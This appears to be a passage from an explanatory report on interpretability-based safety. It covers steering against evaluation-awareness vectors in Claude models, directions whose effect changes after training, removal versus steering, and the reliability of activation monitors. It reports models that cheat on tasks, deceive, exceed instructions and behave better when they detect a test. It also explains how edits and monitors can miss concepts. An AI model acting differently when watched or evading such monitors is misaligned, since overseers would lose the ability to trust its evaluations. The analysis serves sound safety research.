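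A rise in misaligned actions after steering is more informative than no change. If steering against a vector causes misbehaviour and the controls do not, the model's good behaviour probably depended partly on what that vector represents. If nothing changes, as in the financial-crime scenarios, the model may behave well for reasons other than awareness of the test, or it may still be detecting the test through a representation that steering did not suppress. Anthropic treats the lack of change as a positive sign about the model's alignment, which is reasonable but assumes that steering suppressed enough of that awareness.

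In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. The researchers used many pairs of prompts to build three vectors, which represented awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They steered against each vector at every layer, with a strength of about a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation. Much stronger steering produced garbled or otherwise unusual text, which limited how much awareness they could suppress.

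The controls were vectors made from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They match the awareness vectors more closely than random directions would, because the researchers built both sets in the same way. Steering against the awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

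Another result in the same card suggests that the vectors may have missed some of the awareness. The researchers made a probe for evaluation awareness from a similar difference in means, and its results correlated only weakly with judgements based on a tool that describes activations in words. We don't know which was more accurate, but if the tool detected real awareness that the probe missed, steering against similar vectors could leave much of that awareness in place.

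Evidence from later models does not settle how much evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports only modest effects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic found that internal evidence of test awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

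The opposite change, telling a model that it is being tested, is easier to test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They suggest that telling Fable 5.2 it is being tested can be enough to improve its behaviour, but not that its good behaviour elsewhere depends on such cues.

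### Why a validated direction can stop working

Developers keep training a model after they find a direction in it, and this training can change the direction's effect. Anthropic had the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview continue transcripts that stopped just before a misaligned action. The final version cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

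The researchers then tried to explain these differences using internal features. They found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, but found no clear relation between the effect of steering a feature and how much its activation had changed. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour.

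An invented example shows how removing a direction can stop preventing a behaviour after further training, even if the activations stay the same. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) when a concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and we remove the direction u = (1, 0). Before further training, later layers double the first number and produce the behaviour if the result exceeds 0.5. After training, they add the two numbers and use the same threshold.

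| Edit when the concept is present | Activation | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Project out u | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract 2u | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

Projection stops the behaviour before the extra training but not after it. A probe that reads the first number works perfectly both times, so you can't tell from its accuracy that projection has stopped working. Subtraction still works because it can outweigh the second number. Projecting out the difference in means, (1, 1), would have worked both times, but training a real network can also change its activations and therefore the difference in means.

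The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 provide some evidence of such changes. An earlier snapshot of the model reacted more strongly when the researchers steered against evaluation awareness, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour partly for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. The later layers may also have come to respond differently to the same kind of steering. In the small study from April 2026 described earlier, projecting out one direction failed at three of four training checkpoints. A developer that relies on a direction therefore needs to repeat the removal test on the version it releases, and again after any fine-tuning.

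A feature's effect can also depend on the strength of the edit, even within one version of a model. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was about to search a computer's running processes for credentials. Steering against a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model carry out the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also made the search less frequent, because the model more often treated the action as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards the feature increased the bad behaviour, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

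Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. If so, erasing the feature might make the action less likely to come up but also weaken the model's reason to refuse when it does. A test without unsafe requests would show only the benefit.

### Ordinary users and people who hold the weights

Removal that fails against someone with the weights may still be useful if almost nobody has them. A user who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune an unlearned model or train probes on its activations, so hiding knowledge can make misuse harder. The same edit offers much less protection if the developer publishes the weights. Customers who can fine-tune a model through a company's service fall in between, because they can retrain the model but cannot see its weights.

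Developers can also leave a dangerous ability in place and restrict who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with legitimate uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic used the same arrangement for the previous version. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable's safeguards include classifiers that block risky exchanges and some harmless ones, and the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Its safety claim therefore covers what users can get from the product, not the knowledge the model contains.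 This arrangement keeps the ability available to approved researchers, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

Steering gives no stronger guarantee than removal. Suppose a model helps with a harmful task when an activation's component along some direction exceeds 5, and the developer always subtracts 4. If a prompt produces a component of 7, steering reduces it to 3 and the model declines, but a prompt that produces 12 still leaves 8, so the model helps. Projection, which sets the component to zero, would handle both prompts if the model carried the concept only along this direction and zero were a safe value, but it could fail if the model also carried the concept elsewhere. Someone who can only send prompts might find either weakness by trial and error.

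For some concepts, though, steering has the advantage of leaving the information in place. A monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent needs those signs to remain readable. Linear erasure would stop any linear probe from finding them at the layer where it is applied, whereas steering by adding a fixed vector would not. A developer who wants to discourage a behaviour and also detect attempts at it may therefore prefer steering to erasure.

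### How reliable the readers are

Any claim that a concept is absent also depends on the tools used to look for it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output.

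Anthropic now runs monitors on its production models that are based on tools for translating activations into text. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still help alongside other safeguards if they catch some problems that the others miss.

The same tools must be more reliable to support a claim of removal, because the claim depends on them not missing the concept. Suppose a tool detects a concept in 90% of the activations that contain it. If its misses were independent, three checks would all miss the concept only one time in a thousand. But if an edit leaves the concept in a form the tool cannot read, every check will miss it for the same reason, and repeating the test will not reveal the mistake.
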